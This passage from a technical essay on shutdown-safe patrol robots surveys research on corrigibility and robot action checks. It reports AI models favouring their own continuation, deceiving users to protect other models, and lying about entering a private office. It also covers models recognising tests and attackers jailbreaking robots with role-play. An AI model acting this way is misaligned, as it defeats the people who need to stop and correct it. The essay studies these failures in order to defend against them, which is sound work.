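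*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) looked for bias in what models recommend rather than in what they do. In each of 1,000 invented scenarios, a model was told that it was the current system and that a candidate with better average test scores might replace it. It had to recommend either keeping the current system or installing the candidate. The researchers then gave the model the same scores but told it that it was the candidate. They counted self-preservation when the model recommended keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second.

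Rates for the 23 models ran from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4, and 13 models exceeded 40 per cent. The bias was strongest when the candidate was better by less than two percentage points. In those cases, models invented risks of switching when they were the model in use, but dismissed the same risks when they were the candidate. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the bias. Qwen3-8B's rate, for example, fell from 85.6 to 41.6 per cent.

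A model can score high on this test without any interest in survival, because when told that it is the candidate, it may argue for the candidate as a salesperson would. The results are still a good reason not to ask a robot whether it needs replacing. They also go out of date quickly, since GPT-5.1 scored 20.3 per cent and its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 61.3 per cent.

A robot might also protect other machines. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal I can't say that* (2026) suggests that models may have learned loyalty from human writing, or that their safety training leads them to treat deleting another system as a kind of harm. Testers working with two patrol robots in the same building should therefore order each one to help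 switch off the other.

Simulated worlds where an agent must find energy to survive are less useful for these tests if their rules already penalise running out, as PEPA's simulator did. They show that an agent can learn to avoid the penalty, but not how it would respond to a guard.

### Why a text test is not enough for a robot

Developers could run any of these text tests on a reasoning model before installing it in a robot, and a model that does badly is a poor choice. A good result is less informative, because a model that behaves safely in text may not do so when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but with the robot they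 often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these aren't rates to expect in a home. But the gap matters for stop tests too, because a model that would obey a written "wait" may not recognise a guard's raised hand. Claude Fable 5.1 also denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations although it knew or suspected it had gone in, so asking a robot afterwards whether it tried to avoid a stop is unreliable.

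### A test for the patrol robot

The designer should first make the order to stop clear. The robot's rules need to state who can stop it, that their orders take priority over patrolling and charging, and how to comply, for instance by standing still where it is. Otherwise the robot may fail only because a rule was badly written, as in the maths test. Once the robot passes with clear orders, the designer can test phrases guards really use, such as "hang on a minute", and orders from people who have no authority.

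Each trial also needs a matched trial that differs in one respect. A robot that is told to wait at 5 per cent charge but drives to its charger appears to be resisting the order. If it waits in an otherwise identical trial with a full battery, the low charge probably made the difference. If it drives off in both trials, it may not have heard the order. The following pairs are worth running.

| First trial | Matched trial | Possible meaning if only the first robot resists |
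|---|---|---|
| A guard stops it mid-patrol | A guard stops it after the last door | It is protecting the patrol |
| It will stay off until morning | It will stop for a minute | It is avoiding a long interruption |
| The owner will retire it for good | It will restart tomorrow | It is protecting its future operation |
| Nobody else can finish the patrol | Another robot will finish it | It is protecting the result |
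| Its own charger is broken | Its own charger works | It lacks an authorised way to get power |

Testers should also run a control trial in which nobody stops the robot. If it changes a setting in the stop-button software in that trial too, the change may be a routine fault rather than self-protection.

The test must give the robot a real chance to resist being stopped. If the stop settings are locked in every trial, a perfect result shows only that the lock works, not how the model would behave without it. The designer can provide a file that appears to control the stop button, while a separate cut-off that the robot can't reach actually stops it. The test should also include subtler ways to resist, such as a route that avoids the guards.

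Testers need to define what counts as resistance before the first trial. Palisade counted only successful interference in the maths test, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any delay, so their rates aren't comparable. For the patrol robot, it makes sense to record separately whether it stopped at once, finished something first, ignored the order, or acted on the guard or the stop mechanism. That way, a two-second delay from a slow model isn't counted together with an edited file.

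The scores should come from timestamped logs that the robot can't change, including its tool calls, file edits, messages, position and battery level. The model's written reasoning is also worth keeping because it can point to a misunderstanding that the designer can fix, but it shouldn't decide the score.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot obeys every order in 300 trials. If its true rate of resistance is r, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no resistance at all is

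(1 − r)³⁰⁰.

The largest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a clean result comes from setting this equal to 0.05:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If a behaviour never appears in 300 trials, its true rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. The limit is about 3 per cent for BlueDot's 100 clean runs, and would be 0.3 per cent for 1,000. For ten clean trials on a physical robot, it would be about 26 per cent.

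Resisting 1 per cent of stops may be too often. If guards stop the robot on three nights in ten, they stop it about 110 times a year, and it would resist about once a year.

The trials also have to be independent, which repeated runs in the same corridor may not be. Say the 300 trials consist of 30 runs in each of 10 scenes. If the results within a scene have a correlation of 0.1, the trials are worth roughly

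300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77

independent ones, and the limit rises to about 4 per cent. More scenes help more than more runs of the same scene. Biyani and colleagues allowed for this by treating each task, with all its responses, as one unit when they calculated their intervals.

Comparing two versions of a robot takes even more trials. A designer needs about 430 trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in resistance from 10 to 5 per cent. At five minutes a trial, testing both versions would take 72 hours on a physical robot. Most of the trials will have to be in simulation, with enough physical ones to check that the simulator's results are reliable.

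The limit applies only to the version of the robot and the conditions tested. Three hundred clean trials in a bright lobby, with a full battery and a guard saying "stop" clearly, do not establish a limit for what the robot will do at 3 a.m. with one door left and 5 per cent charge.

### When the model suspects a test

All these calculations assume that the robot behaves in tests as it would at work, but current models often detect when a situation looks artificial. Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it didn't comply at once. In 33 per cent of those without advance warning of the shutdown, its reasoning raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge. With a warning, the figure was 89 per cent, though there were fewer such runs.

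A model that thinks the shutdown is a puzzle may try harder to get around it, which would make its behavior look worse in the test than it would be in real use. If it thinks the shutdown is a safety test, it may behave especially well. The designer can't correct for this by adding a margin, because suspecting that the shutdown isn't real can shift the result in either direction.

A better solution is to make the test more ordinary. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues place temptations in logs, schedules and policy documents, where an employee might come across them, and keep threats of replacement out of the instructions. Biyani and colleagues asked other models to judge which of their tests looked like evaluations. Tests made from real developers' conversations were significantly harder to recognise as evaluations than tests made from benchmarks.

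The same method would work for the reasoning model on the patrol robot. A designer could take the log of a real Tuesday night, insert "wait here" at 2:10 a.m. and record the model's next tool call, then repeat this at hundreds of points in logs from other nights. To test the body, guards can run unannounced drills during normal shifts, using the usual button and words. If the robot stops less reliably in the drills than in the scheduled tests, the designer should rely on the drill results.

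## Setting objectives that give no reason to resist being stopped

In the patrol robot example, a finished patrol was worth 10 points, the chance of a stop was 0.3, and disabling the stop button subtracted 1 point. The robot's expected score was therefore 7 if it left the button alone and 9 if it disabled it. A designer can reverse that ranking by changing what the robot's objective counts, without modifying the button. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this but have tried only a few of them on trained systems.

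### Paying the robot for a stop

The most direct method makes a stop worth as much as a finished patrol. If the robot also receives 10 points when a guard stops it, the plans score

leave the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10

disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9.

Utility indifference adds a correction to an AI's score so that the AI values being stopped as much as continuing. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) introduced the method with the example of an AI that a person can blow up at the first sign of defection. If the AI valued the explosion exactly as much as a successful defection, it would have no reason to seize the detonator first, since that would only complicate its plan. The designers would need to be able to add the correction, but they wouldn't need to understand the AI's goals.

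Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, write the corrected objective as

U = U(normal) if nobody presses the button

U = U(stop) + f(a) if somebody does.

U(stop) rewards shutting down properly, and a is what the robot did before the press. The correction is

f(a) = E[U(normal) | no press, a] − E[U(stop) | press, a].

The first term gives the robot the reward it would have expected if the button had not been pressed. The second subtracts the reward it expects from shutting down, so that it has no reason to seek a stop either.

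A fixed reward for being stopped is simpler but less reliable. In the example, any reward between about 6.7 and 11.4 points works. Below that range the robot disables the button, and above it the robot would give up a point to get itself stopped. If the robot loses only 0.1 points by tampering, the range shrinks to 9.7 to 10.1. The value of the patrol also changes during the night. If the lifts fail and the rest of the patrol is worth 4 points, a robot promised 10 points for being stopped has an incentive to get the button pressed. The correction f avoids this by changing with the robot's expectations.

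Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective won't give up any of its normal score to change the chance of a press. Unfortunately, it won't give up any to keep the button working either. Suppose the wire behind the patrol robot's button has come loose, and reporting it would take 0.1 points' worth of patrol time. The robot scores 9.9 if it reports the wire and 10 if it ignores it. Even if U(stop) gives a terrible score to a robot that can't stop, f cancels that score along with everything else in U(stop), so the robot carries on with a loose wire. In Soares and colleagues' own example, an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt on command.

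The correction has another odd effect, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the lifts fail on half of all nights, and the patrol then earns 0 points instead of 10, so the robot expects 5 on average. The robot could arrange to be stopped on only those nights, perhaps by blocking the guardroom door until somebody presses the button. Every night without a stop would then earn 10 points, and the correction would give the robot 10 on the bad nights too.

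*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version of the compensating reward, whose size is set only once the agent has reached a place where people can stop it. An agent with this reward may still have a reason to avoid such places. For example, a patrol robot might avoid any floor with a guard on it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, try to remove the agent's influence over the event instead. Their example is a concert robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults and later earns points for selling drinks to people who wear one, so it gives everybody a wristband. The problem disappears if the points depend on whether the customer would have received a wristband if the robot had checked every ID, because the robot can't change that. Similarly, a patrol robot's reward could depend on whether a guard would have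 stopped a robot on a standard route. But an actual stop would then no longer change the robot's objective. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this version is no use to people who want actual control, and they offer a more complicated one for that purpose.

These proposals are still theoretical. They specify an objective but not a method for training a system to pursue it, so they are easiest to use when an engineer writes the objective by hand.

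### Putting less at stake

If the night's work is worth only 3 points, the robot has little to protect:

leave the button alone: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1

disable the button: 3 − 1 = 2.

More generally, the robot leaves the button alone as long as V is below c/p, which is about 3.3 here. The margin is small enough that if the chance of a stop rises to 0.35, leaving it alone scores 1.95 and the robot disables the button.

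The designer has to make a stop forfeit less work. Dividing every number in the reward by three wouldn't help, because c is made up of lost time and would shrink by the same factor. One way is to make each floor a separate job, give credit as soon as the floor is finished, and have a program outside the robot assign the next one. The robot must also place no value on floors it hasn't yet been assigned. A robot with months of logs can easily predict that another floor is coming, and if it values that floor too, the stake is back to 10.

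*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related proposal by Dalrymple for objectives that make an agent prefer to shut down after a set period. Limited evidence from language models is consistent with this idea. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's models complied every time when they could hand in their answers before shutting down.

Some proposals go further and make shutdown the goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that receives negative rewards everywhere except in the shutdown state, where the reward is zero. It shuts down at the first opportunity, so it is safe but does no useful work. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends a more practical version, in which people shut the agent down in return for useful work. If such an agent escaped control, it would shut itself down.

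A robot whose goal is to be shut down could break windows to make guards switch it off, because that is quicker than checking every door. Soares and colleagues raise this problem, and *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that it isn't so serious. But the problem seems serious enough to rule out the method for a heavy robot that works among people.

### Making the robot unsure what people want

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, the robot tries to do what a person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is, so it treats the person's decision to press the switch as information about what they want. The robot isn't given a reward for being stopped.

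Suppose the patrol robot is about to cross a laboratory. Continuing is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, because there may be an experiment on the floor. The robot can't tell which case it is in, but the guard can, and stops it only in the bad case. A stop is worth 0. The options score

defer to the guard: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

disable the button: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 0.

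Guards make mistakes, of course. If the guard makes the wrong decision at rate e in both cases, deferring scores

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e.

Deferring loses its advantage when e reaches 7/13, or about 54 per cent, which is a surprisingly high limit. The robot would still defer, by 0.5 to 0, to a guard who tossed a coin and was wrong half the time. The limit is high mainly because the robot knows so little that going ahead without the guard is a poor bet.

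The protection therefore weakens as the robot learns. If the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that crossing is fine, disabling the button scores 8.7 and deferring scores 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the guard's error rate. The robot then stops deferring if the guard errs more than 12 per cent of the time. If the penalty for disabling the button is 0.1 points instead of 1, that limit falls to 3 per cent.

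An agent can also be confident about the wrong things. Soares and colleagues imagine designers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The designers assume they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. But the agent is uncertain only about things like whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring will teach it what people want.

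Thorstad is more optimistic and suggests letting people say how strong their concerns are, but this helps only if the robot already gives weight to what worries them.

Cullen and colleagues count three approaches to the shutdown problem that have experimental support: safe interruptibility, a method by Hudson, and the proposal they tested themselves. Their list does not include the off-switch game.

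### Comparing only nights of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training an agent to have preferences only between histories of the same length, measured as the time until shutdown. A patrol robot trained this way would prefer a full night with forty doors checked to a full night with thirty. It would have no preference between a full night and one in which a guard shuts it down at 2 a.m.

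| | A guard stops it early | It works the full night |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0 | 10 |
| Disable the button | −1 | 9 |

An agent that disables the button loses 1 point in either column. An ordinary agent accepts that loss because disabling the button makes the right-hand column more likely. Thornley's agent has no preference between the columns, so it has no reason to give up the point. Thornley compares it to a customer at an ice cream shop where a spinning wheel picks the flavour. If the customer has no preference among the flavours, they won't slip the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

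Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent adds up its utility for each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Leaving the button alone then scores 0 + 10 = 10, and disabling it scores −1 + 9 = 8. The agent behaves like a person who is certain they can't change when they will die. That person might still save for retirement, and the robot can still spend the first hour charging so that later hours go better.

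The agent can also look after its body. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, so a flat battery or a fall down the stairs doesn't count. In Thornley's example, a rubbish-collecting robot has to cross a busy road. Crossing at once carries a 50 per cent chance of being wrecked and has an expected value of 2, while waiting for a gap has an expected value of 3, so the robot waits. This is close to ideal for a patrol robot, because the designer wants it to protect its battery but not interfere with its stop button.

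#### Training it

A reward called DReST is meant to produce these preferences. The agent plays the same small task many times in a row without remembering its earlier choices. The reward for collecting a coin of value c is

r = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where i is the number of the current run, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected at this length. λ is below 1, and Cullen and colleagues set it to 0.9. Take the third run with two lengths available. If the agent chose the long version twice before, choosing it again multiplies its reward by 0.9, while switching to the short one multiplies it by about 1.11. Variety pays, but an agent without memory can't take turns, so its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

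*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* first tried this with simple agents on small grids. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Each grid had coins and a button that delayed shutdown, so agents could choose a shorter or longer run. The trained agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 with two learning algorithms, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing two lengths equally often. They were also 11 and 18 per cent better than ordinary agents at collecting the coins available at their chosen length. The researchers hadn't expected this improvement, and suspect that random choice kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

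The most relevant results are in a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions in which every outcome was certain. They then tested the models on 500 questions of a new kind, in which the model could give up some of its score to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
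|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models had never practised this kind of choice, so the training did generalise. It is still far from a solution, since a robot that accepted a loss to avoid a stop 23 or 30 per cent of the time would be unacceptable. Llama also generalised too far, becoming less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length. In an earlier experiment, where delaying shutdown meant influencing a human overseer, the rate for a smaller Llama model fell from 91 to 47 per cent. All these models were choosing from written lists rather than controlling a robot.

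#### What it costs

Thorstad objects that the method makes agents worse at their tasks. On a grid where the long game offers far more coins than the short one, the trained agent still plays the short game half the time, and its loss grows with the number of coins it forgoes. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be richer if they don't pay. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

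Thornley's answer to the first point is that outside a grid, no action fixes the time of shutdown for certain, so a competent agent never faces the choice that makes it pick at random. The tax comparison is harder to answer, and Thornley concedes that these agents will be reckless. Suppose the patrol robot can save a point's worth of time by racing through the corridors, but racing makes a guard almost certain to stop it. The robot races anyway, because racing scores a point more whether the run is short or long. Thornley replies that people can then stop the agent and retrain it to dislike whatever it did. That is a reasonable plan for an agent that handles bank accounts, but a heavy robot may hurt somebody before it is retrained.

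The argument also requires that an agent give something up by resisting. If the floor without guards has just as many doors, the agent loses nothing by patrolling it, and the theory no longer rules out that choice. Thornley suggests also training agents to dislike resisting, since even a "weak and patchy aversion" would give them something to lose. An agent could still prevent its own shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds its factory on top of its stop button because the site is convenient, and recommends having several ways to stop an agent so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

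Researchers disagree about whether preferences with gaps would last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with such preferences will tend to make commitments that fill the gaps. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* responds with theorems meant to show that the gaps needn't lead an agent into choices that are worse by its own standards. The disagreement matters in practice for a robot that reviews its own goals every night, because each review is a chance to fill the gaps.

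### Learning the right lesson from a stop

A robot that learns from experience can learn to avoid being stopped even if its designer never mentioned stopping. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns a higher reward. But it often rains, and then a person has to stop the robot and carry it in. These interruptions lead the robot to underestimate the reward for working outside, so it learns to stay indoors.

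The same thing could happen on patrol. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a round of the lobby and 8 for a round of the basement. Guards stop it on three of every ten lobby rounds and never go to the basement. If the robot averages the rewards it received, it values a lobby round at 7 points, so it moves to the basement, where nobody can stop it.

Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two common ones update the value of an action towards

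SARSA: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a).

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and Q is the estimated value of an action in that situation. SARSA uses a′, the action the robot actually took next, even if a guard forced it. Q-learning uses the best action available, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimate. The Q-learning robot still values the lobby at 10 and keeps patrolling it. Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that a modified version of SARSA can be too.

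This keeps training from creating a reason to avoid guards, but the robot can still work one out by planning. A reasoning model that has never been stopped can infer from the guards' schedule that a stop will end the patrol. Hudson's method, which Cullen and colleagues describe briefly, is meant to address planning as well. It trains agents to act as if they could reject a stop request without penalty, and then to accept the request when they receive it.

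The principle is also useful for the robot's nightly review. If the log records a patrol that a guard cut short as "failed", the robot will look for ways to prevent the next failure. If the log records it as "ended by guard", the robot has no failure to fix.

### Penalising side effects and limiting how much is enough

An impact penalty subtracts points for changing the world more than the task requires:

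R(total) = R(task) − λ · (change compared with doing nothing).

If disabling the button counts as a change worth 3 points, that plan scores 10 − 1 − 3 = 6, which is less than the 7 for leaving the button alone. Change is hard to measure, however. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) measures it by how much an action alters the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Disabling a stop button helps with almost any goal, so it should receive a large penalty. The paper's agents behaved cautiously on small grids even when the other goals were random.

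The patrol robot could also avoid being stopped by choosing the floor without guards. This changes almost nothing in the building, so a penalty for physical changes would miss it. Soares and colleagues object to penalties because an agent that still has a reason to resist will search for a method the penalty doesn't cover. They consider it a mistake to run that search at all, even if the designers expect it to fail. They liken the penalty to an unnecessary refrigerating element, added to a toaster that burns the bread so that it competes with the heating coil.

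A bounded objective weakens the robot's reason to resist being stopped by setting a level that counts as enough. Suppose the robot gets its full 10 points for checking 90 per cent of the doors and nothing for the rest. Once it reaches 90 per cent, perhaps at 4 a.m., it would lose no points by being stopped and one point by disabling the button. Before then the original calculation applies, so the bound removes the reason to resist only for the last part of the night.

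Homeostatic objectives also have an upper limit, but the robot never finishes meeting them. A battery loses charge every hour, so a robot that values being at 80 per cent charge has a reason to keep running so that it can recharge. A limit on doors per night is safer than a limit on charge because the robot can finish each night's work.

### When nobody has written the objective down

Most of these methods assume that someone can edit the agent's objective. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) proposes an AI with no stake in its own survival, but acknowledges that language models trained on human feedback have no explicit utility function to edit.

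Some robots have an explicit score elsewhere. The planner in Liu and colleagues' office robot chose actions by their total reward, and an engineer could add Soares and colleagues' correction there. The nightly review rewrites parts of that reward, so it would have to be unable to change the correction. The correction would also cover only the planner, so the language model that sets the goals could still plan to avoid the guards.

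For the language model itself, a designer can keep missions short, label stops neutrally in the logs and state clearly who may stop the robot. The designer can also train the behaviour directly. Thornley's method does this with a numerical reward, but developers more often start from written rules. They collect or generate situations in which a rule applies, let the model respond, have people or another model grade the responses against the rule, and adjust the weights to make well-graded responses more likely.

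Microsoft published draft rules of this kind for its own models in September 2026, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there are no results yet.

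In theory, a strict ranking that always puts accepting a stop first is stronger than a penalty for tampering, because it works regardless of the mission's value. A penalty has to grow with that value. But a trained network only approximates such a ranking, and the approximation is likely to be worst in situations that the training left out. The models that Biyani and colleagues tested stopped in the great majority of cases. Training on instructions presumably contributed, but the test wasn't designed to separate its effect from others.

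The training examples for a patrol robot should therefore cover the same kinds of inconvenient cases as its tests, including orders from people who have no right to stop it. In some examples, the robot should find a loose wire behind its stop button and get full marks for reporting it, even if the patrol runs late. That would teach the robot to maintain its button, which utility indifference does not do.

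Mao warns that this training may teach a model to express calm about its own shutdown while keeping whatever preference it had before. Mao's experiment can't rule this out, because it involved fine-tuning a model on 500 invented texts and measuring changes in its wording, not in its behavior when somebody tried to stop it. Graders can make the same mistake if they credit a robot for saying it is stopping while it keeps moving, so they should score only what the robot does, as in the tests.

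## Checking actions before they reach the motors

Even a well-trained reasoning model may choose a dangerous action in an unusual situation. Action checks are meant for those cases, and they apply whatever the model's reason for proposing the action.

### One push through four layers

Suppose a cleaning trolley blocks the patrol robot's corridor, and the reasoning model proposes `push("trolley", "left", 1.0)`, which would move it one metre to the left. A cleaner is kneeling behind the trolley, and only their shoes are visible beneath it.

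The first layer is written rules included in the reasoning model's instructions, such as "don't move anything a person is using". If the model fails to detect that someone is using an object, it won't apply the rule. These rules work only through the reasoning model, so strictly speaking they aren't an action check.

A second model then examines the camera image and the proposed call, and estimates whether the push could hurt anyone. It may detect the shoes because this check is its only task. Ordinary code then tests logical conditions, such as whether anyone is within a metre of an object the robot is about to push. The code is predictable, but it depends on other software to detect the cleaner. Finally, a controller near the motors limits the push to perhaps 0.2 m/s and 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift 5 kg. The controller has no information about the cleaner, but these limits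 may still prevent a broken hand.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If three layers each independently missed 10 per cent of dangerous actions, only 0.1 per cent would get past all of them. But layers that share a camera don't fail independently. If 5 per cent of dangerous actions involve a person the camera can't see, at least 5 per cent will get past all the layers that rely on it, however many there are. A force limit is useful partly because it doesn't rely on the camera.

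### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind popularised the term "robot constitution" in January 2024 with AutoRT, a system in which language models proposed tasks for a fleet of office robots. The models used a written constitution to decide which proposals to reject. Its first rule, taken from Isaac Asimov's stories, was that a robot may not injure a human being. Other rules excluded tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. The robots also stopped if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a person with an off switch kept them in sight.

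A robot that is collecting training data can easily exclude whole categories of tasks, since it can always do something else, but a patrol robot can't refuse every task that involves people. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, from Google DeepMind and Princeton, therefore looked at how to generate constitutions instead of writing each by hand. It also introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, which tests semantic safety. Semantic safety concerns dangers that depend on what things are and how people use them. For example, putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove is dangerous even if the robot doesn't collide with anything.

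The second version, described in *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, starts from accounts of injuries and from the operating limits of particular robots. Generative models turn these into realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe, and the tested model has to recognise the risk and intervene. The researchers also trained models to reason explicitly about the limits of the robot they were controlling, which helped the models keep to those limits.

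An agent can recognise a danger and still plan unsafely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes AGENTSAFE, a 2025 benchmark with 1,350 hazardous tasks, and reports that even models with good perception refused almost none of them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes from the same benchmark that many agents perceive a hazard but fail to plan around it.

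ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, is closer to a test of an action check because the model has to decide what to do with a robot's tools. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that it measures. The patrol robot would need all of them:

- refusing a task that breaks an operating limit, such as carrying a load that is too heavy
- triggering a protective stop when a part fails or a person comes too close
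- keeping the motor model away from tasks it probably can't do, such as opening an unfamiliar kind of door
- asking for help when an instruction is ambiguous, for instance when a guard says "close that door" and two are open.

In the announcement of Gemini Robotics 2, Parada describes this benchmark but gives no scores. The announcement calls ER 2 Google's safest robotics model so far on two other measures, following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Hansen and Xu say ER 2 also beats other companies' leading models on both. These are the developer's own tests, and a ranking doesn't show how often the robot will fail to detect someone.

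More specific figures came in November with the ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, it contains hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones. The older model, ER 2, resisted 82 per cent of these attacks, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent. The report presents these as scores on the new benchmark, but EconoTimes writes that Google didn't say which test they came from. The higher score is for Argon, not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the motor model released the same day.

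凤凰网 reports that on more than 200 real tasks, version 2.5 had a success rate 30 to 100 per cent higher than the previous baseline, depending on the task, and finished 20 to 30 per cent faster. Some of the time saved may come from shorter pauses. But if the arm itself moves 25 per cent faster, it carries 1.25² = 1.56 times the kinetic energy into anything it hits, so the designer needs to check the speed and force limits again after such an upgrade.

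### RoboSafe's executable checks

*RoboSafe* (2025) combines two of the layers. A model judges the scene and writes a logical condition, which ordinary code then tests. The system treats the robot's planner as a black box, so a designer can add it without retraining anything.

Suppose a household robot proposes to turn on a microwave with a fork inside. A vision-language model acting as the guard lists the visible objects and their relevant properties, such as "metal" or "sharp". It then searches a memory of earlier situations for the three most relevant, using the score

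S = w · [0.6 · (similarity of action) + 0.4 · (similarity of context)].

The weight w keeps the more numerous harmless examples from crowding out the dangerous ones. Each example contains an explanation in words and a short test in code. Guided by these, the model explains the present risk and writes a new test, which for the microwave might be

`action == "turn_on_microwave" and "fork" in microwave_contents`.

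A Python interpreter runs the test, and the guard blocks the action if the result is true. The designer can read the test afterwards, which is an advantage over a model that outputs only "unsafe".

Some dangers depend on the order of actions. At the start of a task, the guard reads the instruction and writes three kinds of rules. A prerequisite requires one action before another, such as removing the fork before switching on the microwave. An obligation requires a follow-up within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. An adjacency rule requires the follow-up to come immediately after the first action. If the robot is about to break a rule, the guard inserts the missing action, then returns the robot to its original plan.

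The researchers tested RoboSafe in a household simulator with three kinds of agent, all using GPT-4o, an old model. They compared it with four other checks. Poex adds safety rules to the agent's prompt. AgentSpec applies rules that people wrote in a small programming language. GuardAgent was built for agents that use computers, and ThinkSafe has a model assess every action. The figures below are averages across the three agents.

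| Check | Dangerous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks carried out safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% | 8% |
| Poex | 75% | 39% | 7% |
| AgentSpec | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| GuardAgent | 54% | 54% | 6% |
| ThinkSafe | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% | 32% |

ThinkSafe prevented nearly as many dangerous tasks as RoboSafe, but it left the robot almost useless. AgentSpec uses fixed rules, which rarely interrupt safe work but miss dangers that depend on the scene. RoboSafe did well at both preventing dangerous tasks and letting safe work continue. Its weakest result was on the long tasks, where it quadrupled the success rate but the agents still failed about two-thirds of the time.

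RoboSafe also remained effective when attackers wrapped the dangerous request in a role-playing story, with 5 per cent of the tasks going ahead. The researchers attribute this to checks based on what the robot sees and has done, independent of the attacker's prompt. However, the checks are only partly independent, because the guard also uses the instruction when it searches its memory and writes its rules about the order of actions.

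Some of the other results are less convincing. The guard's first eight examples came from a separate part of the same benchmark as the test tasks, so it started with examples of similar dangers. RoboSafe reportedly added only 0.02 seconds per action, but that probably excludes the time the model takes to write the code that is then run. The guard was demonstrated on a physical arm only twice. It stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a person, in both cases after the arm had picked up the object.

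The guard also saves new tests for later use if they run without an error, but a test that runs can still be wrong. If the patrol robot's guard wrote a test that treats every closed door as a hazard, it could keep retrieving that test as an example for months. New tests therefore need the same outside approval as new skills.

### Training the motor model to avoid harm

Another approach is to make the motor model less likely to propose a harmful movement. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists SafeVLA, which does this through constrained learning. In its general form, constrained learning gives every run both a reward for the task and a separate cost for harm, then looks for the behaviour that will

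maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d.

E is the average over training runs, and d is the most harm the designer will accept. A common way to solve this is to maximise

E[reward] − λ · (E[cost] − d)

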